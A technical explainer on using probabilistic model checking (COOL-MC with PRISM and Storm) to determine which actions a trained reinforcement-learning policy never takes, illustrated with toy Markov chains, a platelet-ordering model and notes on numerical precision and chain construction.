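# Finding the actions that a trained reinforcement-learning policy never takes

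## Policies, Markov chains and unused actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a sequence of decisions by rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation, which is now usually a neural network. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) trains such a policy to order blood platelets in a model of a regional blood bank. Platelets keep for about five days, so ordering too many wastes donations, but ordering too few endangers patients. The policy can order any number of units from 0 to 30, which gives it 31 possible actions. The problem is to determine which of these it never takes.

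The network's weights don't list the policy's decisions. Watching the policy run gives only a partial answer, because an order size that hasn't appeared in a thousand simulated weeks may still appear in the next one. An exact answer is possible when there is a probabilistic model of the environment. The policy makes every choice in that model, which leaves only chance, so a computer can visit every situation that chance can lead to and record the action the policy picks there. An unused action is one that the policy picks in none of those situations. Gross calls this kind of search "action reachability analysis". Few papers apply it to trained neural policies, and most of them are by Gross and a handful of co-authors.

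### The environment model

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states S, a starting state s₀, a finite set of actions Act, a transition function Tr, and a reward function. Tr(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function matters for training but not for finding unused actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A state in the platelet model records the day of the week, the stock at each remaining shelf life, any pending order, and whether ordering or demand comes next.

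Tr does not have to be defined for every state-action pair. An action a is enabled in state s if Tr gives probabilities for it there; otherwise a policy cannot take it there. At weekends, the platelet model enables only the zero-unit order. On weekdays, it enables any order size that, added to the current stock, totals at most 30 units, so the 30-unit order is enabled only when the shelves are empty. Since no policy can order any units on a Sunday, the absence of Sunday orders is no evidence about what the network learned.

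*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) includes a toy MDP with four states. State 0 is the start, state 2 represents survival and state 3 represents death.

| State | Enabled action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0 | state 1 (probability 0.7), state 2 (0.3) |
| 0 | a1 | state 1 (0.4), state 3 (0.6) |
| 1 | a0 | state 2 (0.8), state 3 (0.2) |
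| 2 and 3 | end | the same state again (1.0) |

The only real decision is in state 0, between a0 and a1.

### What remains once the policy has chosen

A deterministic policy π always chooses the same action, π(s), in a given state s. A stochastic policy assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s and samples from that distribution. The policies here are memoryless, meaning that they use only the current state.

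Putting a deterministic policy into an MDP yields its induced Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are

Tr(s, s′) = Tr(s, π(s), s′).

The right-hand side is the MDP's transition function with the policy's choice filled in. The left-hand side has no action because the policy has already chosen one. Suppose the toy policy picks a0 in state 0. The chain then moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3. The chain omits the row for a1, which is enabled but unused.

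Some policies receive a transformed version of the state. In the sepsis study, the MDP numbers its states with integers, but the network receives 47 clinical measurements for each state. The formula then uses π(O(s)) instead of π(s), where O is the function that maps a state to the policy's observation. In the platelet model, O returns the state unchanged, so the formula uses π(s).

A state is reachable under a policy if the induced chain has a nonzero probability of entering it from the start. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) gives the same definition. Reachable states can be a small part of the model. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the software of that name, describes a taxi environment with 8,576 states, of which the trained policy's chain contains 252.

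For a stochastic policy the chain's probabilities are a weighted sum over the actions:

Tr(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

If the toy policy picks a0 with probability 0.9 and a1 with probability 0.1, the probability of going from state 0 to state 1 is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross, 2025) uses this formula for policies that run on quantum circuits, where measurement makes the choice of action random.

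What "never" means depends on whether the policy is deterministic or stochastic. The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled a stochastic policy by following only its most probable action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, followed every action with a probability above zero and compared the results. In a wall-climbing game, the chain grew from 8,192 states to 40,960, and the probability of eventually colliding with an object rose from 0 to 1. A neural network that computes action probabilities with a softmax, the usual final layer for this, gives every action a probability above zero, though it may be tiny. Strictly speaking, such a policy uses every action that is enabled in a reachable state. Gross defines the platelet policy as deterministic, so in that study an action is never taken if the policy does not return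 it in any reachable state.

The chain holds states and probabilities but not actions, so each state needs an action label before anyone can search the chain for actions. The label names the action that the policy picks in that state. In the toy chain, states 0 and 1 carry the label "a0" and no state carries "a1". One label per state is enough for a deterministic policy but not for a stochastic one, which may take several actions from the same state.

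### Model checking and its language

Probabilistic model checking computes the probability that a stated property holds across all of a probabilistic model's behaviours. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. The user writes a precise description of the system, the software expands it into explicit states and transition probabilities, and a solver computes the answer from a set of equations to a chosen numerical precision. This method doesn't use sampling, so even a path with a probability of one in a billion is included in the calculation and weighted by that probability.

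Papers in this literature express the properties in a formal language called probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. The properties here rely almost entirely on three of its operators.

"Eventually", written F, is true of a path that at some point reaches a state of a given kind. In the toy chain under a0, the probability of eventually reaching survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86.

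"Eventually within B steps", written F<=B, adds a deadline. In the same chain, the probability of survival falls to 0.3 with B = 1, because the route through state 1 takes two steps.

"Until", written U, requires one condition to hold at every state before another becomes true. Gross uses it to describe paths on which the blood bank's stock stays at five units or more until the shelves are empty. On such a path, the bank runs out of platelets in one burst of demand, without a period of low stock that would have warned the staff.

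A PCTL property with a probability threshold is either true or false. For example, P<0.1 [ F "death" ] is true if the probability of eventually reaching death is below 0.1. It is false in the toy chain, where that probability is 0.14. Writing P=? instead returns the probability. With action labels, a1 is unused exactly when P=? [ F "a1" ] is zero.

If a user applies the same query to the MDP before fixing a policy, PRISM reports a minimum or maximum over all possible policies, as the manual page *The P operator* explains. Volk and colleagues give an example from Orchard, a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The best policy for collecting the cherries gets them all with probability 0.912, which is the highest probability any policy can achieve. A policy that maximises the chance of winning the whole game gets them all with probability 0.773.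 An auditor looking for a policy's unused actions needs the second kind of result, which describes one particular policy and comes from the induced chain.

### PRISM, Storm and COOL-MC

PRISM is both a modelling language and a model checker. PRISM models consist of guarded commands such as

[a0] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=2);

which is the first row of the toy table. The name in square brackets is the action. The condition before the arrow is the guard, and the command is enabled in the states where the guard is true. After the arrow come the possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the platelet and sepsis studies PRISM supplies the language and another program does the calculation.

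That program is Storm, a model checker that began at RWTH Aachen University. Storm accepts PRISM files and several other formats, and answers queries about both Markov chains and MDPs. It has no built-in way to represent a trained neural network.

COOL-MC connects the policy to the model checker Storm. It can train a policy in an environment written in PRISM, or take one already trained in a matching environment. To build the Markov chain, it begins at the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. It then passes the finished chain to Storm. COOL-MC only needs the network's output for each state, so it can handle any number of layers and neurons, although a larger network takes longer to query. According to Gross and Spieker, it does require discrete states, discrete actions and a policy without memory.

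### Three questions about an absent action

"The policy never does this" can be an answer to any of three questions, which need different evidence.

Whether the network outputs a given action on any input at all depends on the network, not on the environment model. The possible inputs include combinations of numbers that no state of the environment produces, such as a patient record with impossible measurements. Showing that no input produces the action requires a proof about the network's arithmetic.

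Whether the policy executes the action in a reachable state depends on the start state and the transition function as well as on the network. Suppose we add a state 4 to the toy MDP, with both actions enabled but no transition leading into it, and the network picks a1 there. Action a1 is still unused because the policy never reaches state 4. If we make state 4 the start state, the policy takes a1 first, even though the network has not changed.

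If the network never outputs an action for any input, the action is usually never executed in a reachable state either, but the executed action can differ from the network's output. The sepsis study describes shielding, in which a safety mechanism replaces an action that would break a rule with a permitted one, so the combined system may execute an action that the network never outputs. The network can also output an action that cannot be executed. According to the documentation for COOL-MC, a policy may choose an action that is not available in the current state, and it receives a penalty for doing so during training. An audit therefore has to specify whether "the policy" means the network alone or the network together with the components that determine which action is executed.

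Suppose the toy policy is stochastic and picks a1 in state 0 one time in a thousand. The policy does use the action, but a hundred simulated runs would miss it about nine times in ten. Model checking can compute how rare the action is, either as the probability that it occurs within a given number of steps or as the expected number of steps before it first occurs. The number of labelled states doesn't measure how often the action occurs, because the chain may spend most of its time in a few states and rarely enter the rest.

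### From planning to trained policies

Researchers studied which states a decision process can reach before they applied such analysis to neural networks. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 1998) uses it to make MDPs easier to solve. Planning methods of the time computed an action for every state, including those unreachable from the known starting state. The paper's algorithm tracks the values of variables instead of listing states one by one. Beginning with the starting values, it repeatedly works out which new values the actions could produce and which combinations of values cannot occur together. In the paper's factory example, a shortage of material for two parts means that nobody can ever assemble the component made from them, so the planner can fix the variable for that component and solve a smaller problem.

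Boutilier and colleagues looked for states that are unreachable "no matter what actions are performed", and therefore unreachable under every policy. The Markov chain induced by a particular policy normally leaves out many more states, because the policy never uses most of the available actions. They also did their analysis before they had a policy, in order to find one, whereas an audit starts with a finished policy.

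The software for exact model checking developed separately. According to the PRISM team's 2024 slides, work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, and its first public release was in 2001. Storm has been under development since 2012 and open source since 2017. Gross, Jansen, Junges and Pérez connected Storm to trained neural policies with COOL-MC in 2022. Their paper discusses two other efforts to combine model checking with reinforcement learning: MoGym, a related tool built on a different model checker, and work by Bacci and Parker that analyses a mathematical simplification of the network instead of querying the network itself.

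At first, COOL-MC's users mostly checked whether a policy reached bad states, such as a collision or an empty fuel tank. Later they also queried the actions themselves. The platelet study, from March 2026, uses action labelling to look for order sizes that the policy never selects, and credits the method to the sepsis study from February 2026. Gross is the sole author of both studies.

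## What the mathematics can establish: never, rarely, and after how long

An induced chain might never enter a state with a given action label, might enter one only in some runs, or might be certain to enter one after a long wait. A five-state chain is enough to show how to tell these cases apart.

| State | Action the policy picks | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | s1 (probability 0.9), s2 (0.1) |
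| s1 | b | s3 (1.0) |
| s2 | c | s3 (1.0) |
| s3 | e | s3 again (1.0) |
| s4 | d | s3 (1.0) |

Every run starts in s0. The policy would pick d in s4, but no transition leads to s4. The table shows the one-way chain, in which a run that reaches s3 stays there forever. The looping chain is the same except that s3 leads back to s0 with probability 1.

### Finding "never" by following arrows

We draw an arrow from one state to another wherever the transition probability is above zero. Starting with the set containing only s0, we add every state that an arrow from the set leads to, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. In the one-way chain, the first round adds s1 and s2, the second adds s3, and the third adds nothing. The labels on these four states are a, b, c and e, so action d is unused. The looping chain gives the same labels.

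The search works because the probability of a finite path is the product of its transition probabilities (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2011, *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*). A product of positive numbers is positive, so a single route of arrows to a state gives the chain a positive probability of entering it. If there is no such route, every path to the state contains a transition with probability zero. Each of those paths then has probability zero, so the probability of entering the state, which is their sum, is also zero.

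The search only checks whether each probability is zero, so changing 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.999999 and 0.000001 would not change the labels. Changing them to 1 and 0 would remove the arrow to s2 and make c unused, like d. The result therefore depends on whether the model assigns zero probability to the right transitions. If a modeller leaves out a one-in-a-million event, the search may label a very rare action as unused.

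Forejt and colleagues run the same search backwards. They start from the target states and repeatedly add any state with an arrow into the set. The states left outside the set at the end cannot reach the target. For action c in the one-way chain, the target is s2 and the search adds only s0, so states s1, s3 and s4 cannot reach c.

The arrows alone also show whether an action is certain. From s0 the one-way chain can move to s1, after which it can no longer take c, so c is possible but not certain. In the looping chain, every state has a route to c. Because the chain is finite, the chance of taking c within a fixed number of steps never shrinks towards zero, so c is eventually taken with probability 1. The model checker PRISM uses two graph algorithms, Prob0 and Prob1, to find the states where a probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. The probabilities on the arrows are needed only to calculate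 how likely an action is and how soon it comes.

### The probability of ever taking an action

Let x(s) be the probability that a run starting in state s ever reaches a target state. It satisfies

x(s) = 1 if s is a target state,

x(s) = 0 if s cannot reach a target state,

x(s) = Σ Tr(s, s′) · x(s′) otherwise, summing over all next states s′.

The last line averages over what can happen in the next step. For c in the one-way chain, x(s2) = 1 and x(s1) = 0, so

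x(s0) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

For d the target is s4. No other state can reach it, so x(s0) = 0.

Without the middle line, the calculation can give badly wrong answers. In the one-way chain, the equation for s3 would become x(s3) = x(s3), which is true of any number. If we choose 0.5, then x(s1) is also 0.5, and the probability of c from s0 comes out as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, which is wrong even though every remaining equation holds. For d, we could satisfy the equations by setting x to 1 in every state, which would give an impossible action a probability of 1.

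The lecture notes *Hitting times and Hitting Probabilities* prove that the true probability of reaching the target is the smallest non-negative solution. The proof shows that, for every n, any non-negative solution equals the probability of reaching the target within n steps plus a non-negative remainder, so no such solution can be smaller than the true probability. Setting x to zero in every state that cannot reach the target selects this smallest solution. In a short program built on the model checker Storm, Volk and colleagues first use graph algorithms to find the states with no path to the target, then use the solver for the rest.

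### The probability within a deadline

An auditor may care less about whether an action ever happens than about whether it happens this month. Let x(s, n) be the probability of reaching a target state from s within n steps. With no steps left, x(s, 0) is 1 for a target state and 0 for any other. After that, a target state keeps the value 1, and every other state follows the recursion

x(s, n) = Σ Tr(s, s′) · x(s′, n − 1).

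Each round uses only the results of the round before, so there is no system of equations to solve.

In the looping chain, a run can enter s2 at step 1. If it goes to s1 instead, it needs two more steps to return to s0, and its next chance comes at step 4. Further chances come at steps 7 and 10. The probability of c is therefore 0.1 after one step, 0.19 after four, 0.271 after seven, and after ten it is

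1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.3439.

In the one-way chain, it stays at 0.1 however long the deadline is, because a run has only one chance. The probability of d is zero at every deadline in both chains.

In a chain with N states, an action is never used if its probability is exactly zero at a deadline of N − 1 steps. This deadline is long enough because the shortest route to a reachable state never visits the same state twice, so it takes at most N − 1 steps. A zero at a shorter deadline does not prove that the action is never used. For example, if a policy can first take an action at step 300, the probability of that action within 200 steps is exactly zero.

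A step is one transition of the model, and one decision may span more than one step. The platelet model takes two steps per day, one for ordering and one for demand, so ten steps cover five days.

### The expected time to first use

Let t(s) be the average number of steps before a run from s first enters a target state. If the run is certain to get there, then

t(s) = 0 if s is a target state,

t(s) = 1 + Σ Tr(s, s′) · t(s′) otherwise.

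Lancaster University's *Markov chains* derives this by considering the first transition. After that transition, the run has taken one step, and the expected remaining time is the average wait from the state it has reached.

For c in the looping chain, t(s2) = 0 and the other equations are

t(s0) = 1 + 0.9 · t(s1),

t(s1) = 1 + t(s3),

t(s3) = 1 + t(s0).

Substituting the last two equations into the first gives t(s0) = 2.8 + 0.9 · t(s0), so t(s0) = 28. Counting trips round the loop gives the same answer. Each trip has a one-in-ten chance of including c, so on average the tenth trip is the first to include it. The nine earlier trips take three steps each, and the run enters s2 one step into the tenth, which gives 9 × 3 + 1 = 28.

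The expected time until c appears is 28 steps, but c appears by step 19 in just over half of all runs and still hasn't appeared by step 28 in about 35% of them. A few very long waits raise the average. For deciding how long to monitor a system, the probability that c appears within a deadline is more useful than the expected time.

### Why an infinite expected time does not prove "never"

In the one-way chain, the expected times to c and d are both infinite, although the policy takes c in one run out of ten and never takes d.

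PRISM's developers explain the result in their FAQ. A query for the expected reward collected before reaching a target returns infinity whenever the probability of reaching it is below 1. Expected time is the special case in which each step earns a reward of 1. The developers say they chose this rule when they designed the property language, because a path that never reaches the target would usually go on collecting reward forever. For time, infinity seems to be the only possible answer, since one run in ten waits a single step for c and the other nine wait forever. The PRISM manual page *Reward-based properties* states the same rule.

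The expected time until a policy takes an action can be infinite even if the action is common. In the one-way chain, the policy takes b at step 1 in 90% of runs and never takes it in the other 10%, so the expected time to b is infinite. It would still be infinite if the policy took b in 99.9% of runs.

This matters for policies with a start-up phase. Suppose a controller goes through some initial steps, settles into routine operation and never returns to start-up. If it takes an action only during start-up, and some runs get through that phase without it, the expected time to that action is infinite because those runs never take it. An action that every run takes during start-up still has a finite expected time. In the one-way chain, for example, the policy picks a only in s0, which no run revisits, but the expected time to a is zero because every run begins there.

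An infinite value therefore means only that the action is not certain to occur. The platelet study reports seven order sizes as "never chosen" because their expected times are infinite, but infinite times on their own do not establish that. The PRISM developers suggest also querying the probability, with P=? [ F "c" ]. Only a probability of exactly zero means "never". If the probability is between zero and one, some runs include the action, and averaging over only those runs gives a finite time, which is 1 step for c in the one-way chain. If the probability is one, the ordinary expected time is finite. A finite expected time, however large, means that the policy will eventually take the action with probability 1.

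These queries assume that the states carry action labels. For models without them, the PRISM developers suggest adding a small module that watches for the action. Adapted to c, its commands are

[c] q=0 -> (q'=1);

[c] q=1 -> (q'=1);

The variable q starts at 0 and switches to 1 when c occurs, so P=? [ F q=1 ] gives the probability that c ever occurs. The module also works for a stochastic policy, and it doesn't change how the rest of the model behaves, although it can add states. Timing figures from q and from an action label can differ slightly for the same policy and both be correct, because the label marks the state in which the policy picks c, whereas q changes only after the transition. In the looping chain, using q raises the expected time from 28 steps to 29 and lowers the probability within ten steps from 0.3439 to 0.271, because a c picked at step 10 registers at step 11.

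### Three ways for an action to be rare

Calling an action rare could mean that few states are labelled with it, that few runs include it, or that it makes up a small share of the actions the policy takes over time. These three measures have quite different values in the example.

| | c, one-way chain | c, looping chain | d, either chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reachable states | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
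| Probability of ever occurring | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long-run frequency | 0 | 1/30 | 0 |
| Expected steps to first use | infinite | 28 | infinite |

The share of states is the easiest to compute, since it only requires counting labels, but it depends heavily on how the modeller describes the environment. If we split s1 into 97 states that record some irrelevant detail, and the policy picks b in all of them, the chain now has 100 reachable states. c's share drops from 25% to 1%, although the policy behaves exactly as before. The exception is a share of zero, which means that the search found no reachable state with the label.

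The probability that an action ever occurs is a useful measure for systems whose runs end, such as the treatment of one patient. It is much less useful for a system that runs indefinitely. If the chain keeps returning to all its states, every action that the policy uses has a probability of 1, whether it occurs daily or once in a million years. The probability that an action occurs before a fixed deadline does distinguish frequent actions from rare ones.

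An action's long-run frequency is the share of steps on which the policy picks it, as the length of the run goes to infinity. To compute it in PRISM, a user can give a reward of 1 to each state labelled c and ask for the steady-state reward, which is the long-run average reward per step. In the looping chain, every trip takes three steps and one trip in ten includes c, so the frequency is 1/30. This agrees with the expected time of 28 steps, because after taking c the chain takes two steps to return to s0 and then 28 more on average to reach c again, for a total of 30.

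Neither a long-run frequency of zero nor an infinite expected time proves that an action is never taken. In the one-way chain, action a has a long-run frequency of zero even though every run starts with it, because a single use is a zero fraction of an endless run. To calculate these frequencies, PRISM first finds the groups of states that the chain can never leave and within which it can get from any state to any other. It then calculates the frequencies inside each group and weights them by the probability of ending up there. Only states in such a group can have a frequency above zero, and in the one-way chain the only group is s3 by itself.

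The weighting can also hide large differences between runs. Suppose that s2 led back to itself instead of to s3, so that a run that took c once would take it forever. The long-run frequency of c would be 0.1, because one run in ten would pick c at every step after the first and the others would never pick it. An auditor could misread that figure as meaning that every run takes c on a tenth of its steps.

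### Zero on a computer

The arithmetic so far has been exact, but model checkers usually work with rounded numbers, and for large chains they solve the equations by repeated approximation. By default, PRISM stops when two successive rounds differ by less than 10⁻⁶, according to its manual page *Solution methods and options*. Storm's default precision is also 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues computed the probability of winning their board game with three different methods, the answers first differed in the seventh decimal place.

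A small change between rounds does not guarantee a small error. Forejt and colleagues give an example in which the solver stops once the change falls below 0.001 and returns 0.74849. The true value is 0.75, so the error is about 0.0015. An error that size would rarely matter for a probability near three quarters, but it can matter a great deal for an action that is almost never taken.

If the probability of moving from s0 to s2 in the looping chain is lowered from 0.1 to 10⁻⁷, action c is still certain to occur eventually. A simple solver starts with x = 1 for s2 and x = 0 everywhere else. Its first round raises the value for s0 to 10⁻⁷ and leaves the others unchanged. If its stopping test uses absolute changes, the solver stops there, because 10⁻⁷ is below the threshold. It returns a probability of 10⁻⁷ from s0 and exactly zero from s3, when both should be 1.

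PRISM avoids this mistake because its graph algorithms establish that the probability is 1 before the solver starts. They don't calculate probabilities strictly between zero and one. Suppose an extra state is added in front of s0 in the one-way chain, again with a probability of 10⁻⁷ of moving to s2. The graph search correctly finds that c is possible from the new state, but the simple solver stops before any nonzero probability has propagated back to it, and prints zero. Measuring changes relative to the values, which is PRISM's default, prevents the early stop. Forejt and colleagues note that relative changes may be more reliable when probabilities are very small.

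Rounding can produce a false zero even when the solver doesn't stop early. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. If an action requires 400 one-in-ten events in a row, its probability is 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which the computer stores as zero. The graph search still finds the action by following 400 arrows.

Interval iteration, an option in PRISM, approaches a probability from below and from above, so the user can see how far apart the two bounds still are. But a result between 0 and 10⁻⁶ could mean that the action never occurs or that it occurs in one run in ten million. PRISM also has an exact engine that uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic, but it is limited to relatively small models, according to PRISM's *Computation engines*.

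For "never", an auditor can avoid the arithmetic altogether by asking a yes-or-no question:

P<=0 [ F "d" ]

This is true exactly when no path leads from the start to a state labelled d, so a model checker can determine whether it holds from the graph alone.

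## Building the chain from a trained neural network

A model checker can check P<=0 [ F "d" ] from a graph alone, but a trained policy doesn't come with one, so COOL-MC has to build it by querying the network state by state. Which states and labels end up in the chain depends on how it is built, so a careless build can make a used action look unused, or an unused one look used.

### The algorithm step by step

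In the platelet study, Gross gives the algorithm as a short procedure that calls itself. For a state s, it does the following:

1. If s is already in the chain, or is irrelevant to the property under analysis, return.
2. Add s to the chain and attach its labels.
3. Query the network for the action a = π(s).
4. For every state s′ with Tr(s, a, s′) > 0, copy that probability into the chain and run the procedure on s′.

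COOL-MC starts the procedure on the initial state. When that first call finishes, the chain is complete, and COOL-MC passes the chain and the property to Storm.

In the toy MDP from the sepsis study, with a network that picks a0 in states 0 and 1, the procedure starts by adding state 0. It gets a0 from the network and finds that a0 can lead to states 1 and 2. It records the transition to state 1 with probability 0.7 and moves to state 1, leaving state 2 for later. In state 1 it gets a0 again, records a probability of 0.8 for state 2, and moves there. State 2 leads only to itself, so the procedure returns to state 1, records a probability of 0.2 for state 3, and finds that state 3 also leads only to itself. It then returns to state 0 and records the transition to state 2 with probability 0.3, but doesn't explore state 2 again. The finished chain has four states and six transitions. The procedure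 doesn't compute where a1 leads from state 0, so the work stays the same however many further states a1 could reach.

Some labels, such as "monday" and "empty", come from the PRISM file, and COOL-MC adds others, including the action labels. A query can combine the two kinds. For example, pr0 is the name of the zero-unit order, so P=? [ F ("pr0" & "monday") ] gives the probability that the platelet policy ever orders nothing on a Monday.

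In the 2022 version of COOL-MC, described by Gross and three co-authors, Storm's own model builder explores the states. At each new state, it calls a COOL-MC function that queries the network and returns the action to expand.

Any change to the policy requires a new chain. If an auditor replaces every 14-unit order with a 6-unit order, the blood bank may reach stock levels that the old policy never produced, and the old chain doesn't include the network's actions at those levels. COOL-MC therefore runs the whole procedure again after each change.

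### What the algorithm needs

The algorithm needs a written model of the environment, normally in PRISM, but users can train the policy elsewhere. Gross and co-authors trained a policy for 100,000 episodes on Frozen Lake, a standard benchmark game, and then checked it against a PRISM model of the same game. COOL-MC assumes no formal relation between the training environment and the PRISM model, so the user has to make sure that they match. A network returns an action for any list of numbers of the right length, so if the PRISM file lists its variables in a different order from the training environment, COOL-MC will still build a valid chain, but for a different policy from the one that was trained.

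The algorithm queries the network once for each state, so the states must be discrete and finite in number for it to finish. Modellers sometimes have to change a model to make its states finite. The platelet model draws daily demand from a Poisson distribution, which has no upper limit, so Gross cuts demand off at 20 units and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Actions must also be discrete. If a controller outputs a steering angle, a modeller would first have to divide the angles into a finite number of settings.

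The policy must also have no memory, since the algorithm visits each state once and records one action. A network that stored last week's demand might order 6 units on one visit to a state and 14 on the next. A modeller can add the stored information to the state if it takes finitely many values, but this multiplies the number of states. The platelet model uses the same method to handle delayed deliveries. An order placed today arrives tomorrow, so the state includes the pending order.

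### Why states cost more than neurons

A larger network takes longer to evaluate, but the number of evaluations depends only on how many states the policy can reach. The platelet policy has three hidden layers of 256 neurons. A bridge-maintenance policy that Gross analysed with the same algorithm in 2026 has four layers of 512 and nearly six times as many weights. A computer can evaluate either network in a tiny fraction of a second, so neither is a serious burden.

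The number of reachable states is much harder to control. One of the 2022 benchmarks is a grid on which an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles. Gross and co-authors ran it on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, with these results:

| Grid | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Building (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
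| 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 3,909 | 314 |
| 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

The chains have 100³, 121³ and 144³ states, one for each way to place three objects on the grid. Adding one row and one column to the 10 × 10 grid increases the number of states by 77%. Adding a third obstacle would multiply the number of states by about 100.

Without a policy, Storm ran out of memory on the 10 × 10 grid, whose MDP has about 119 million transitions. Fixing the policy made the problem fit in memory. It removed only 7% of the states but three quarters of the transitions, because each state kept only one action's transitions. Fixing a policy removes a much larger share of the states when the policy visits only a small part of the environment. Gross points out in the sepsis study that COOL-MC can analyse the policy's chain without building the full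 MDP, which matters when the MDP is too big to build.

Building the chain takes almost all the time. For a simplified version of the Atari game James Bond, COOL-MC took 1,997 seconds to build a chain of 159,744 states, and Storm took 0.28 seconds to check it. Further queries about actions therefore take little time once the chain is built, provided that it contains all the states they require.

### States that a property leaves out

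The procedure's first step skips states that are irrelevant to the property. If the property is an eventual stockout, F "empty", a run that reaches an empty state has already satisfied it, so the builder can stop there and save time. Storm's developer documentation lists a function that determines from a formula which states the builder can treat as terminal.

An until property can stop the builder even earlier. The query about stock staying at five units or more until the shelves are empty is settled once stock falls to four, because that run can no longer satisfy it. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives an example with a taxi model. Storm builds 8,560 of the model's states to check whether the taxi can complete two jobs, but only 6,880 if the property also forbids carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel, because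 it stops at every violation.

Skipping states that are irrelevant to the original question doesn't affect its answer, but it can mislead a search for unused actions. A real blood bank keeps ordering after a stockout, and the 30-unit order is enabled only when the shelves are empty. If the builder treats empty states as irrelevant to the stockout question, it doesn't query the network there, and a search of that chain will find no 30-unit orders even if the network would place them. The platelet study's chains for stockout and for full inventory differ slightly in size, which Gross attributes to which states are relevant to each query.

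An auditor can avoid the problem by building the chain for a question about the action itself, such as F "pr30". The builder may then stop at the first state labelled "pr30", but that state is enough to prove that the policy uses the order. If there is no such state, the builder explores everything. The resulting chain is safe only for that order size, because an action that first occurs after a 30-unit order could still be missing. To check all 31 order sizes, it is simpler to turn off early stopping and build one complete chain. Storm's documentation describes a way of choosing building options "assuming that the given formulas are the only ones to check", so anyone who reuses a chain for a new query should first find out which formulas it was built for.

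The environment model can have the same gap. According to COOL-MC's documentation, the simulator stops at terminal states and doesn't execute any transitions from them. If a modeller makes running out of fuel a terminal state, no setting in the builder will show what the taxi policy does with an empty tank.

### When the label and the executed action differ

A network can pick an action that is not enabled, but the chain still needs a transition. In the weight-writing study, COOL-MC instead takes the first enabled action in alphabetical order, and the bridge study does the same. The label might then name either the action that the network picked or the one that the environment executed.

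Suppose the toy network picks a0 in state 0 and a1 in state 1, where only a0 is enabled. The environment executes a0 in both states. If the labels record the network's picks, state 1 is labeled "a1", and P=? [ F "a1" ] returns 0.7 even though the environment never executes a1.

The opposite error is also possible. If the network picks a1 in both states, a run from state 0 reaches state 1 with probability 0.4, where the environment executes a0 instead. Neither state is labeled "a0", so a0 looks unused even though 40% of runs include it. This mistake is worse for a safety audit, because the report would list an action as "never taken" when the system takes it regularly.

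The transition probabilities are correct in both examples because they come from the executed action. A stockout or survival probability computed from them would therefore also be correct, so the auditor could not tell from it that the labels are wrong.

The platelet study's definitions assume that every action is available in every state, but its model restricts orders by capacity and blocks them at weekends. If the alphabetical rule applies there, an order too large for the remaining space is replaced by pr0, which means no order, because pr0 comes first alphabetically and is always enabled on ordering steps. The model also alternates between ordering steps and demand steps, and the only action enabled on a demand step is dm. If a demand step is labelled with the network's raw output, the label could be an order that the blood bank never places.

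Giving each state two labels, one for the action the network picks and one for the action executed, would remove the ambiguity. Another option is the small monitoring module that the PRISM developers suggest, whose variable q changes only when the environment executes the command. The network was trained without q, so the user must hide it from the network, and COOL-MC has a setting for this. COOL-MC's documentation also advises modellers to make every action available in every state, mainly to speed up training. This prevents any mismatch between the picked and executed actions, but the modeller must then decide what happens when the policy orders more than the shelves can hold.

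### Policies that choose at random

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that trained the platelet policy, normally produces a network that gives each action a probability. A developer can deploy the network by sampling from those probabilities or by always taking the most probable action. These are different policies with different chains, so an auditor has to know which one is in use.

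For the sampled version, Gross and Spieker first build a smaller MDP that contains, for each reachable state, every action with a probability above zero. They then form the chain by merging each state's actions into one set of transitions, using the weighted sum Σₐ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′).

They compared this construction with the shortcut of following only the most probable action, and also built the full MDP without any policy:

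| Query | States, most probable action only | States, actual distribution | States, full MDP | Result, most probable action only | Result, actual distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crosses the road | 123 | 496 | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 8,192 | 40,960 | 40,960 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 625 | 15,625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The query for Crazy Climber, the wall-climbing game, has no time limit, so even a tiny chance of collision per step can add up to certainty. The result of 1.0 therefore shows only that the sampled policy will collide at some point if the game goes on long enough, not that it is likely to collide at any given step.

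In Avoidance, both versions collide with probability 0.84 to two decimal places, although the sampled policy can reach 25 times as many states. That two policies have the same safety probability is no evidence that they use the same actions. Building and checking the larger chain took 1,325 seconds, compared with 1.5 for the smaller one.

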